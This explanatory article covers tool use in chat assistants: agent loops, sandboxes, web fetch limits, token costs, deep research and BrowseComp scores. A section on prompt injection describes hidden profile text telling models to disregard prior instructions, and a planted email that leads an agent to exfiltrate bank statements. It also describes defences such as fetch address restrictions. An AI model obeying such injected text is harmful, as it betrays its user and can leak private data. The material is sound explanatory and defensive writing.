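# Web fetching and code execution in chat assistants: what one request can now do

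## How a chat assistant uses tools

A chat assistant is a product that lets a person converse with a large language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to predict how a given text continues. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. At first these products could only reply with text. Their makers have since connected the models to tools, so one message can now start a long chain of automated steps. Tools are software that searches the web, opens pages, runs programs, or acts in a person's email, files and accounts.

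A user might ask a chat assistant to compare three phone contracts and chart what each would cost over two years. With text alone, the model can explain what to look for and, if the user pastes in the prices, calculate the totals. It cannot look up this week's prices, because its knowledge of prices stops with its training data. It can write a program that draws the chart, but something else has to run the program.

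Each tool fills one of these gaps. Web search returns a list of pages that match a query. Suppose the list shows phone contracts at 30, 24 and 18 dollars a month. Web fetch retrieves the content of one address and gives it to the model. In this example, the sellers' pages show that the 24-dollar contract has a 40-dollar set-up fee and rises to 34 dollars a month after a year, and that the 18-dollar contract requires 299 dollars up front for the handset. Code execution runs a program that the model has written, which here adds up the cost over 24 months and draws the chart. The totals are 720, 736 and 731 dollars. Based on the headline prices alone, the 18-dollar contract would have seemed by far the cheapest, at 432 dollars.

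Code execution also lets an assistant work on the user's own data. In *My review of Claude’s new Code Interpreter*, Willison (2025) gave Claude a spreadsheet and a screenshot of a published chart and asked it to recreate the chart. Claude wrote and ran Python code that plotted the right numbers on the first attempt. Getting the averaging, curved lines and title to match the original took five more messages.

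### The tool call and the loop

The model uses a tool by writing a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and fills in details such as the words to search for. Software outside the model carries out the request and returns the result as text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this as a contract in which the developer specifies which operations exist and what form their inputs take, and the model determines when to use them. The model receives each tool's description and results but not the code behind it, so the result is its only information about what happened when the tool ran.

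That result goes into the context window, which is the text a model can read at one time, including the conversation and all tool results. Developers measure the window in tokens, the units of text that models read and write. A token is about three quarters of an English word. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* lists a default window of 500,000 tokens, or very roughly 375,000 words, for one current model, GPT-6.1 Sol.

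A single tool call is seldom enough, so tool calls run in a cycle called the agentic loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program on the user's computer combines the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's message into one prompt and sends it to the model. The model then produces either a final message or a tool call. If it produces a tool call, the program executes it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt to the model again. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent of this kind as a language model plus such a program, which it calls a "harness" and which builds prompts, calls tools and keeps track of the state of the work.

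For the phone contracts, the loop might involve one search, three fetches and one program. If the program crashes, the model receives the error message like any other result and can write a corrected version in the next round.

The loop normally ends when the model writes a message without a tool call, which may be the answer or a question for the user. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, this kind of run ends when Claude judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. Because the model makes this judgement itself, a closing message that the chart is ready and correct proves little unless someone has added a separate check. The loop can also end when the model reaches a length limit, refuses to continue, or reaches a provider's cap on the number of rounds. In many products, the user can also interrupt it.

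Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, enough to exhaust the context window. Products deal with this by replacing the older part of the conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns in *How Claude Code works* that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may get lost when this happens. A user who wrote "don't change the billing file" at the start of a long run therefore cannot assume that the instruction is still in the text the model reads hours later.

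### Where the tools run

Software other than the model carries out every tool call, so what a call can do depends largely on whose computer that software runs on and whose access rights it has. It can run on the provider's servers, in an application that a developer has built on the model, or on the user's own machine.

When a subscriber asks Claude or ChatGPT about phone contracts, the provider's servers usually do the searching, fetching and computing. The code runs in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes the sandbox used by Cowork, the part of Claude that takes on longer tasks. Each cloud session gets its own sandbox, which exists only until the session ends. Programs inside it cannot reach private networks, and all outgoing traffic passes through a checkpoint that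 they cannot reconfigure, which blocks any address not on an allow-list. If the program that draws the phone chart mistakenly deletes every file in the sandbox, the user loses some working files and can ask again.

Developers can also write their own tools for applications they build on a model. A phone company, for example, might build a service assistant with tools that look up tariffs, read customer records or change a plan. The company's own program receives the model's request and runs the operation with whatever rights the company has given it. Anthropic reports that the vast majority of tool use is of this kind. The design of the tools limits what a mistake by the model can do. If the only tool reads the price list, the model cannot mistakenly move a customer to another contract.

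An assistant can usually do the most when it runs on the user's own machine. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works in the folder where the user starts it and can run any command the user could type there. It saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can undo the edit. Anthropic notes that there is no such copy for actions on remote systems, such as databases and live services. A command run on a laptop can reach those systems if the laptop holds the credentials, and a mistake there may be permanent.

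Even an assistant that runs entirely on the provider's servers can send an email the user regrets if the user has connected a mailbox. Cowork keeps the authorization tokens for connected apps out of the sandbox, and Anthropic's servers make the calls to those apps. That stops a stray program from stealing the tokens, but it does not stop the assistant from sending the email. Bolin mentions a similar gap in Codex, whose sandbox covers only the built-in tool for running commands. Tools the user adds from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

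### Consumer assistants and coding agents

These arrangements lead to two kinds of product. A consumer assistant is a general chat product whose tools run mainly on the provider's computers. A coding agent reads, changes and runs software, often with the user's files and credentials.

ChatGPT now has both a Chat mode, for quick questions and searches, and a Work mode, for longer tasks such as researching a market or preparing a presentation. OpenAI launched Work in July 2026, and its *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes the mode as able to stay with a project for hours. On the web and on phones, Work runs in the cloud and has no direct access to files on the user's computer. Codex, the coding agent, can work with local folders, code repositories and the command line. Anthropic has a comparable pair in Claude and Claude Code. Gemini Spark is a consumer assistant,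 which Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026) presents as an agent that runs on Google's cloud and keeps working while the user's laptop is closed.

The boundary between the two labels has become blurry. OpenAI built Work using Codex technology, and in the desktop app Work can use local files and programs if the user permits it. Codex can also run coding tasks on OpenAI's computers. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* explains that Claude's cloud sessions can reach folders on a user's computer through the desktop app, but only while that app is open and connected. In July 2026 OpenAI counted more than 5 million weekly users of Codex, of whom more than 1 million used it for work outside software development. The two labels are best read as describing where a product normally works, since its settings and connections can extend its reach a long way.

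Chat assistants gained these abilities over about four years. In 2022 Yao and colleagues published ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between written reasoning and the use of tools. The technical primer *Claude Code* compares the loop of today's coding agents to ReAct. In 2023 OpenAI gave ChatGPT its first web browsing feature and Code Interpreter, which runs Python in a sandbox. In October 2024 Claude gained a tool that ran JavaScript in the user's own browser. Codex became available on the command line in April 2025, and in September 2025, as Willison recounts, Claude gained a sandbox on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic brought Claude Code to the web in October 2025 and introduced Cowork in January 2026, under the slogan "Claude Code for the rest of your work". By October 2026 it was merging Cowork with ordinary chat for individual subscribers, so that Claude decides whether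 a request needs a quick answer or a long task. On December 2, 2026 OpenAI extended "dots" to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. Dots are assistants that take on standing responsibilities and look for ways to help before the user asks. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices a price cut on a television the user has already bought, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

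### Prompt injection

A model that fetches web pages reads text written by strangers, some of it aimed at models. Cameron Mattis, an executive at the payments company Stripe, suspected that software was writing the recruitment messages he received on LinkedIn, so he added a line to his profile asking any language model to disregard its earlier instructions and include a recipe for flan. He soon received a recruiter's email containing a flan recipe, The Daily Dot reported in *Can’t believe this actually works*. Another LinkedIn user used the same method to get messages in Old English addressed to "My Lord", according to Tom's Hardware in *LinkedIn user hides AI prompt injection in bio*.

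This is prompt injection, in which a model treats instructions hidden in a page, file or message as if its user had given them. The recruiter wanted a message based on the profile, but the model followed one line of the profile as a command. Someone selling phone contracts could try the same trick to get their own offer ranked first. *Understanding prompt injections* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a similar case with an apartment listing, and a worse one in which a user asks an agent to answer overnight email and a planted message leads it to send the user's bank statements to the attacker. Security specialists call that outcome exfiltration, the sending of private data to someone who should not have it.

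In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this problem with an old attack on databases, in which someone types a database command into a field meant for, say, a name. Programmers can stop that attack completely by passing the field's contents to the database separately, in a form it will never execute. David C argues that language models offer no such separation. The user's request, the developer's rules and the fetched page all arrive as tokens in one sequence, and the model only predicts the next token.

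Developers add labels that show the model where the user's words begin and where a tool's output begins, and they train it to give tool output less authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much these labels affect the role a model internally attributes to a piece of text. They trained simple classifiers to estimate that role from the model's internal activity, using identical passages under different labels so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the labels. They then gave a conversation about gardening to gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model whose internals anyone can inspect. With the correct labels, the classifiers identified the model's own reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85%. The figure was 83% without labels and 85% when the researchers labelled the whole conversation as the user's words. Across several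 models, text written like a user's message was also mostly classified as user text when it was labelled as tool output, as a command hidden in a web page would be.

So the models relied largely on how the text sounded. This fits the LinkedIn cases. Mattis surrounded his line with bits of code that he said were not valid, and the Old English profile presented its instructions as coming from an "admin". The method requires access to a model's internals, so the explanation is only a plausible inference for the closed models behind most consumer assistants.

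Opinions differ on whether anyone can fix this inside the model. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody ever will, at least not as completely as programmers fixed the database attack. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) agrees that labels and warnings create no hard boundary, but treats better separation as an open research problem. Its candidates include blocks of text that cannot trigger actions and a separate program that decides which content may authorize an action. The second is close to David C's advice to rely on fixed limits outside the model. He cites a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party would get. The phone comparison can easily meet this rule because it needs no access to the user's mail or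 money. Answering the night's email is much harder to fit under the rule, since strangers wrote the messages and the assistant needs the mailbox to answer them.

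## One request traced: search, page fetch and code in Claude

Anthropic documents its web tools in enough detail to trace the phone comparison through Claude step by step. The documentation covers the Claude API, which developers' programs use to send requests to the model, so settings in the Claude app may differ. Suppose a developer has built a shopping assistant on the API, and a user asks it to compare phone contracts from five sellers and chart the cost of each over two years.

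### From the question to the cited answer

The developer's program sends Anthropic the user's message and a list of tools. For web search, web fetch and code execution, the developer only has to give the tool's name and version and any limits on its use. Because Anthropic runs these tools on its own servers, several searches and fetches can happen before the developer's program receives anything. Anthropic's *Tool reference* lists three current versions of web search and four of web fetch. In the newest versions, the model by default calls the web tools from inside programs it writes. Developers can also have it call them directly, which is simpler and is described first here.

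Claude begins by searching. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, it searches when a request depends on current or changing information, such as prices, and answers without searching when the subject is stable. A question about a single fact typically takes one to three searches, while a comparison can take ten or more. The developer can supply the user's country or city, which matters for phone contracts. Each search result includes a title, an address, the date the site was last updated, and encrypted content. To continue the conversation, the developer's program must send the encrypted content back unchanged so that Anthropic's servers can restore it for the model.

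Next the model selects which results to open. An older edition of Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documentation describes this step only as selecting the most promising results. If the model skips a seller's page, that seller is left out of the comparison and no error message appears. For each page it selects, the model writes a tool call containing the address, and the server returns the page's text, title and retrieval time.

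After the fifth page, the model writes a program to add up the costs and draw the chart. The program runs in a sandbox that Anthropic's *Code execution tool* describes as a Linux container with Python 3.11, one processor, 5 GiB of memory and 5 GiB of storage. Unlike the Cowork sandbox, which can reach approved addresses, this one has no internet access. If the model makes a mistake when copying prices into the program, the program therefore can't check them against the fetched pages. The sandbox returns the program's printed output, any error messages and a number that is zero if the program ran to the end, even if the chart is wrong.

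The model then writes the answer. Claims drawn from search results always have citations, each with an address, a title and up to 150 characters of the cited text. Citations for fetched pages are off unless the developer turns them on. In this example, the set-up fees and price rises decide the comparison, but they come from fetched pages and could appear without citations under the default settings. The program calculates the two-year totals, and readers have to redo the sum to check them.

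### The limit of ten rounds

By default, the server limits this loop to ten iterations per request, according to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*. An iteration is one round of the loop. The phone comparison takes eight: one for the search, five for the fetches, one for the program and one for the answer. Three more searches, run one after another, would exceed the limit.

At the limit, the server sends back the model's output so far, labelled "pause_turn". The request has technically succeeded, but the work is unfinished, and a program that ignores the label may present the partial answer to the user as complete. To continue, the developer's program sends the paused response back unchanged, with the same tools and no new message from the user. According to Anthropic's *Server tools*, the program must also send the sandbox's ID if the model has been running code. Otherwise a new sandbox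 starts, and any files from earlier in the turn, such as a half-finished chart, are lost.

A continued turn can pause again. Anthropic advises developers to set their own cap on continuations, and its sample program stops after five requests, which allows up to 50 rounds. The default limit therefore determines how often the developer's program can stop or continue the turn, not the total work one message can trigger. Batch requests, which run without a user waiting, have a higher limit.

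Control can also return to the developer earlier. For example, the developer might write a tool that lets the shopping assistant look up the user's current contract. If the model calls that tool and web fetch at the same time, the server returns both calls without running the fetch. The developer's program looks up the contract and sends back the result. The server then fetches the page, and the model continues.

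### What web fetch can retrieve

Web fetch can read only plain text, HTML (the format of ordinary web pages) and PDF files, according to Anthropic's current documentation, including the Chinese edition, *Web fetch 工具*. Trying to fetch a video or a spreadsheet produces an error.

Pages that depend on JavaScript are a more common difficulty. Many shops use JavaScript, code that runs in the visitor's browser, to fill in prices after the page has loaded. According to the older edition of the documentation, web fetch does not support such pages. The current edition omits this, but Anthropic's *Browser use tool* still recommends a full browser for them, so the limit probably remains. In the phone comparison, the model might receive a seller's headings and small print but no price. A browser would solve this, but the developer has to run it, and Anthropic warns that the model's actions in it can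 have real effects.

Web fetch may also return a stored copy of a page. Developers using either of the tool's two newest versions can turn this off. Anthropic advises doing so only when the user explicitly asks for the latest content or the source changes quickly, because fetching a fresh copy takes longer. If phone prices changed on the first of the month, an answer based on a copy from the day before would give the old price, even though it cited the correct page.

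Developers can set three further limits, each with a complication:

- **Number of fetches.** There is no default maximum. Failed fetches count towards any maximum the developer sets, and so do fetches made before a pause, unless the model made them from inside a program.
- **Domains.** A developer can list the only domains the tool may contact or the ones it must avoid, but not both. Web search accepts entries for part of a site, such as example.com/blog. In web fetch such an entry never matches anything, so a developer who puts it on the list of blocked domains has blocked nothing.
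- **Length.** The tool cuts off text beyond a chosen number of tokens. It does not apply this limit to PDFs. If a seller explains a price rise at the bottom of a long page, the cut may remove it.

When a fetch fails, the model receives a short error code and continues the turn. The possible errors include a page that does not load, an address longer than 250 characters, too many requests in a short time, and a PDF too large for the request. The developer's program still receives a successful response. If one of the five sellers' pages fails to load, the user learns of it only if the model mentions it in the answer or the developer's program checks the codes.

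Anthropic also restricts which addresses the tool may fetch. An address must have appeared in a message from the user, in the result of a tool that the developer runs, or in an earlier search or fetch result. The tool refuses an address that appears only in the model's writing, in the developer's standing instructions, or in the output of the code sandbox. It also refuses an address that seems to contain a password or access key, unless the user or developer supplied that password or key. According to the newest documentation, developers can switch off any of the permitted sources. For example, they can exclude a tool that prints whatever the model gives it, since the model could use that tool to make an address it wrote itself fetchable.

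This rule is meant to prevent exfiltration. An attacker might use hidden instructions to make the model write private data into an address on the attacker's site, and fetching that address would deliver the data. Willison (2025) judged the ban on addresses the model constructs to be the most effective part of the policy against common attacks of this kind, though he considered a short list of allowed domains much stronger. An attack in July 2026, described in a later section, got around the rule.

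### What five long pages cost

Fetched text takes up room in the context window, and the model rereads the whole window at every round. Anthropic estimates that an average 10 kB web page comes to about 2,500 tokens, a long 100 kB documentation page to about 25,000, and a research paper in a 500 kB PDF to about 125,000. Suppose all five sellers have 100 kB pages and the model fetches them one after another. The table counts the tokens from those pages, but not those from the instructions, the search results or the model's own writing.

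| Model call | Pages in context | Page tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| After the first fetch | 1 | 25,000 |
| After the second fetch | 2 | 50,000 |
| After the third fetch | 3 | 75,000 |
| After the fourth fetch | 4 | 100,000 |
| After the fifth fetch | 5 | 125,000 |
| Total | | 375,000 |

The pages add 125,000 tokens to the context, but the model reads 375,000 in total over the five calls. It writes the program in the call after the fifth fetch. In one more call, it reads the program's output and writes the answer, which brings the total to 500,000. If the user asks a follow-up question, the model reads the same 125,000 tokens again.

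The total grows faster than the number of pages. For n pages of this size, the calls that follow the fetches read 25,000 × n(n + 1)/2 tokens. Ten pages require 1,375,000 tokens, almost four times as many as five. If the model instead requests all five pages in one round, the next call reads 125,000 tokens, and the whole job takes 250,000 tokens rather than 500,000.

Claude Fable 5.2 costs 8 dollars per million input tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, so 500,000 tokens would cost 4 dollars at the full price. Caching reduces this to about 1.08 dollars. The provider keeps its processing of text that has not changed since the previous call and charges less when the model reads that text again, which for Fable 5.2 is 20 cents per million tokens. The first reading of the five pages therefore costs 1 dollar, and the other 375,000 tokens cost 7.5 cents. This assumes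 that caching covers all the repeated text, and it ignores any charge for storing the text. Web fetch has no fee of its own, and web search costs 10 dollars per 1,000 searches, so the single search in this example adds one cent.

### Filtering a page before the model reads it

Most of a 100 kB page about a phone contract has nothing to do with the price. In February 2026 Anthropic introduced dynamic filtering, now the default in the newer web tools. With it, the model writes a program that runs in the sandbox, fetches a page, extracts the relevant part and prints it. Only the printed part enters the context window. The sandbox still has no internet connection of its own, so the program passes the request to the fetch tool, which runs on Anthropic's servers.

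Suppose that each program prints 1,000 tokens of prices and conditions. In the five calls after the fetches, the model then reads 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 tokens of page text, a total of 15,000 instead of 375,000. The final call brings the total to 20,000 instead of 500,000. Reading those 20,000 tokens costs 16 cents at the full price of Fable 5.2. The model also has to write the programs, and writing costs 40 dollars per million tokens, five times as much as reading. Five programs of 500 tokens each would add 10 cents.

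The saving carries a risk because the model has to write the filter before it has read the page. A filter that keeps only lines containing "per month" would drop a line about a 299-dollar upfront charge for the handset. The model would then compare the contracts with no sign that anything was missing, unless it printed more of the page to check.

Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) reports a large gain in accuracy and a more modest saving in tests of two models on two sets of difficult search questions. The answer to each BrowseComp question is a single fact chosen to be hard to find. Each DeepsearchQA question has many correct answers, and the model has to find them all. Its F1 score combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it found.

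| Test and model | Without filtering | With filtering |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 46.6% |
| BrowseComp, Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 61.6% |
| DeepsearchQA (F1), Sonnet 4.6 | 52.6% | 59.4% |
| DeepsearchQA (F1), Opus 4.6 | 69.8% | 77.3% |

Anthropic summarizes this as an average improvement of 11%, measured in percentage points. Relative to the starting scores, the gain is about 25%. The models used 24% fewer input tokens, much less than the 96% saving in the phone example, which depends on very long pages and very short extracts.

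Total cost, measured as token use weighted by price, fell for Sonnet 4.6 on both tests but rose for Opus 4.6. Anthropic notes that the cost depends on how much code the model has to write. The company was testing its own product, on models it has since replaced, so the figures are better evidence that filtering helps than of how much it helps today.

### Many tool calls in one program

Dynamic filtering is one use of a more general method that Anthropic calls programmatic tool calling. Developers can also make their own tools available to the model's programs. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* gives the example of checking whether 20 employees stayed within their expense budgets. With ordinary tool calls, the model requests the records 20 times, and thousands of expense items pass through its context window. With programmatic calling, it writes one program that looks up all 20 employees,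 compares their spending with their limits and prints the names of those who went over.

The program runs in the sandbox until it calls one of the developer's tools, then pauses. The developer's software carries out the call and returns the result to the program, which continues. The model reads nothing until the program has finished. The phone comparison could work the same way. After the search, one program could fetch all five pages and print 5,000 tokens of prices and conditions. The model would read them twice, before writing the chart program and again before answering, for a total of 10,000 tokens of page text.

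The method suits work in which the same step applies to many items. It does not help when the model must read one result before choosing the next step, as when a seller's page refers to a separate document for the full conditions. In Anthropic's own tests, the method cut billed input tokens by about 38% on a project-management benchmark with 75 tools and left accuracy unchanged. On τ²-bench, which covers customer service for airlines, shops and telephone companies, the model makes only one or two calls at a time. Scores there also stayed the same, but costs rose by about 8%.

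Packing many calls into one program also weakens some of the limits described above. One round of the loop can now contain dozens of fetches, so the ten-round limit does little to restrict how many pages a request opens. Developers can also leave the raw search and fetch results out of the response once a program has used them. This shortens the response, but a developer who later investigates why the assistant gave a wrong price will not find the original page text in it.

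### Other providers, and what websites see

OpenAI, Google and xAI offer developers similar tools but divide the work differently. In late 2025, OpenAI's web search tool could also open a page and find text within it, and a separate tool ran Python. Google had one tool for search, another for reading addresses in the prompt and a third for running Python. Its page-reading tool tried a copy from Google's index before fetching the live page. xAI combined web search and page reading with a search of posts on X, and also ran Python on its servers. A developer who moves the phone assistant from one provider to another has to recheck which pages it can read, how fresh they are and which limits apply.

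Websites can often tell that an assistant is visiting, because a program that requests a page normally sends a user agent, a short line of text identifying itself. In May 2025 Willison gave Claude a link and found that its fetcher's user agent included "Claude-User". OpenAI uses "ChatGPT-User" for pages that ChatGPT opens at a user's request. The site also receives the address the assistant asked for, and Anthropic notes that publishers may keep that information under their own policies.

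Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to state which automated visitors they accept. Compliance is voluntary, and providers differ in how they treat the file when a person has asked for the page. Anthropic lists robots.txt among the reasons its fetch tool refuses an address, so a phone company can keep its prices out of the comparison by blocking Claude's fetcher in the file. OpenAI told site owners in late 2025 that the file might not apply to its ChatGPT-User fetcher, because users start those visits. Google's guidance was that fetches triggered by users generally ignore the file. Requests made with Anthropic's browser tool come from the developer's network, so they carry the developer's network identity instead of Anthropic's.

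## Answering questions that take many page loads: deep research and BrowseComp

The phone comparison needed one search and five pages. Other questions need far more because the evidence is spread across many sites or the right page is hard to find. Chat assistants handle such questions with a feature usually called deep research. The user asks one question, and the assistant searches and reads for several minutes or longer, then writes a report with citations. OpenAI added deep research to ChatGPT in February 2025. Google, Anthropic and the search company Perplexity have similar features.

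A deep research run takes between 5 and 30 minutes, according to OpenAI's *Research with ChatGPT* (2026), while an ordinary search typically takes a few seconds. At launch, OpenAI said the feature drew on hundreds of online sources. Two hundred sources in 30 minutes would come to nine seconds each, so a user can't check the reading as it happens and has to wait for the report.

### From one question to a report

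OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* describes the current version, in which ChatGPT first proposes a research plan that the user can edit. The user can also upload files, limit the research to certain websites, or tell ChatGPT to favour those sites while still searching the rest of the web. Deep research can read from connected apps such as Google Drive but can't change anything in them. During the run, the user can interrupt to narrow the question or change the sources. The finished report comes with a list of the sources used and a history of the assistant's activity.

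The commercial products are closed, but some researchers have published systems that do the same job. Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof (2025), in *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents*, started with a simple one called Open Deep Research. It turns the user's question into a single search query, opens the top result and has a model answer from that page. It got none of 60 difficult test questions right. Their improved version works in five steps:

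1. The model picks out the most specific details in the question, such as names, dates and places, and writes a few sub-questions based on them.
2. The program takes one sub-question and submits it to a search engine several times, because the ranking changes from one attempt to the next. It keeps the addresses that come up most often.
3. The model reads each page and extracts only the facts that bear on the sub-question. The program stores them with the page's address.
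4. The model reviews everything found so far. It proposes an answer, rates its confidence and lists which details of the original question the answer fits. It can also add new sub-questions, so the search branches as it goes.
5. When the search ends, the model writes the final answer from the stored findings.

The search ends when the model has an answer and its confidence in it is not low, when it judges that continuing is pointless, or when it runs out of time or allowed rounds. Because the model rates its own confidence, a confident mistake can end the search early. Step 3 carries another risk, because the model writes the final answer from extracts. If it misread a page while extracting, the report can repeat the error and still cite the correct page.

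The improved system answered 6 of the 60 test questions, while the Anthropic and Google products that Allabadi and colleagues tested in 2025 answered none. Today's models do far better, as the scores below show, but OpenAI describes its own product in much the same terms, saying that it plans, searches, evaluates sources, refines its queries and combines the findings.

Some newer systems also divide the work among several agents. A coordinating model gives each agent part of the question, the agents search and read at the same time, and the coordinator combines what they find. For the phone comparison, five agents could take one seller each. Each agent has its own context window, so one agent's long, unproductive search does not fill the others' windows. However, every agent uses tokens, so a team usually costs more than a single agent.

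### How BrowseComp questions work

OpenAI released BrowseComp in April 2025 to measure how well models find obscure information on the web. Models with fast browsing tools had already mastered older tests of simple facts, such as SimpleQA, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research* (2025). BrowseComp has 1,266 questions on subjects including entertainment, science, history and politics. Answering one can require visiting tens or hundreds of websites.

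Allabadi and colleagues explain that BrowseComp's question writers worked backwards. A writer first chose the answer, such as a person, place or thing, and then wrote a question asking for it from a set of facts that together would identify it. The writers also made sure that another person could not solve the question within ten minutes, and that ChatGPT, with or without browsing, and an early version of deep research all failed on it.

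One question asks for a short-lived television series from the 1990s. One of its actors was born in Tennessee, another immigrated from the Caribbean, and a third had a father who worked in law enforcement for over thirty years. Searching for all of this at once is unlikely to help, because the three facts may not appear together on any page. The father's career may appear only in an interview or an obituary.

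Starting with the clue that leaves the fewest candidates is more promising. Suppose a searcher finds 40 actors from the Caribbean who worked in American television in the 1990s and who together appeared in 100 short-lived series. The searcher would have to open 100 cast lists and look up where the other actors were born. If six of the series also had an actor from Tennessee, the next step would be to read about the families of the remaining actors in those six. The whole search could easily take 150 pages, while checking a proposed answer takes about four (one cast list and three biographies).

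This difference also makes the test easy to grade. The grader compares a short answer with the stored one, and the score is the share of questions answered correctly. Developers often use a model as the grader. For example, when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.7 graded the answers.

A writer who works backwards knows that the chosen series fits the clues but can't easily rule out every other series from the decade. A model that finds another matching series would get no credit for it.

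### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 scores are now mainly of historical interest. They come from several compilations and different models, so small differences between them mean little.

| System from 2025 | BrowseComp score |
|---|---|
| Simple browsing tool | 1.9% |
| o4-mini without tools | 6.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | 49.7% |
| OpenAI deep research | 51.5% |
| ChatGPT agent | 68.9% |

The figure for simple browsing comes from *What Is BrowseComp?* (Wells, 2026), an article for the software company Galileo. The score without tools is from *General AI Assistant Reasoning on BrowseComp*, and the other three are from *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, both on Wizwand, a website that collects published test results.

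o4-mini is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and it could sometimes recall or deduce an answer from its training data, so the first two scores do not mean that browsing made models worse. A browsing tool adds little if the model stops after a few searches. The scores are also low partly because OpenAI's question writers kept only questions that ChatGPT had failed to answer. Deep research, which combined a reasoning model with a long search, answered about half.

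Results were similar in Chinese. *BrowseComp-ZH* has 289 questions in 11 fields, also written by starting from known answers. Most models scored below 10%, and OpenAI's deep research scored highest, at 42.9%.

By September 2026 the best models answered about nine in ten of the original questions. The table gives scores that the developers reported during 2026, collected by Steel.dev, which maintains a leaderboard for the test.

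| Model | Reported in 2026 | One agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 91.5% | – |
| Kimi K3 | July | 91.2% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 90.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 90.4% | 92.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | 88.0% | 93.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June | 84.7% | 86.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 84.3% | 88.5% |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the same figures for the company's two models and Claude Opus 5. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are newer than any model in the table.

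Teams of agents scored 2 to 5 percentage points higher than single agents, a small gain compared with the progress since 2025, though there was little room left for improvement. The gaps between the top models are even smaller. If the developers used all 1,266 questions, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Opus 5 by about nine.

### What the score cannot show

A BrowseComp score measures a whole system, including its search engine, token budget and method of handling a full context window. In the filtering test described in the previous section, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 61.6%. With a budget of up to 10 million tokens and automatic summaries of earlier work, the same model scored 83.7%. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored 69.0% or 78.6%, depending on how the system cleared out old material. AREX-2, a much smaller model that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence trained for research, scored 84.0% when allowed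 up to 1,500 turns per question. That nearly matches Claude Opus 4.8, so allowing more turns can make up for much of a model's smaller size on this test.

OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to many models, tested four models with four search services. Its best result was 89.0%, for Claude Opus 5 using Perplexity's search for up to 25 rounds. The margin of error, 86.2% to 91.3%, includes the 90.8% that Anthropic reported, so this outside test roughly supports Anthropic's figure.

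Live search is a further difficulty because its results change and search companies do not disclose how they rank pages. Chen, Ma and colleagues argue in *BrowseComp-Plus* that this makes scores hard to reproduce and comparisons between agents unfair. It also prevents researchers from separating the quality of the search engine from that of the model. Their version of the test uses a fixed collection of documents instead of live search.

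Answers can also leak onto the web when researchers discuss test questions online, and a model searching for the clues may find a page that gives the solution. Anthropic checked its Claude Opus 4.6 results for such cases. After improving its detection method, it found three more unintended solutions in the single-agent run and counted them as wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. It found eleven in the multi-agent run. When it blocked the leaked pages and reran those questions, the model still answered eight correctly. The leaks found at this stage account for only about a quarter of a percentage point, but Anthropic's first method had missed them, and the effect could be larger for a developer that does not look for leaks.

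BrowseComp's biggest limitation is the type of question it asks. OpenAI recommends ordinary search for a fact such as last year's Olympic attendance, and deep research for a question such as what influences attendance at large sporting events. The second question has no single correct answer. A report on it might make fifty claims, some right and some wrong, and leave out an important factor. The model can also stop working on a BrowseComp question once an answer fits every clue, but it has no similar way to tell when its list of influences on attendance is complete.

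Results on open-ended work are therefore less impressive. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Hong did not test deep research products, but picking out the key findings is a large part of the purpose of a research report.

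### Do the citations support the claims?

BrowseComp gives full credit for a correct name even if the model cites the wrong page for it. Citations matter more in a report, where they are the reader's main way of checking the claims. The most detailed recent audit is *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), by Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers.

The team tested 14 models on research questions from BrowseComp and DeepResearch Bench, a set of tasks that call for long reports. Each model ran in the team's own research agent, which required citations and a minimum amount of searching, so the results describe the models and not finished products such as ChatGPT's deep research. A program split each report into sentences, matched them with their citations, retrieved the cited pages and tested whether each link worked. A model judged whether each page was on the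 same topic as the sentence that cited it, and whether it supported the specific facts, numbers and dates. The team reviewed between 50 and 100 of the judgements about factual support by hand to calibrate them.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
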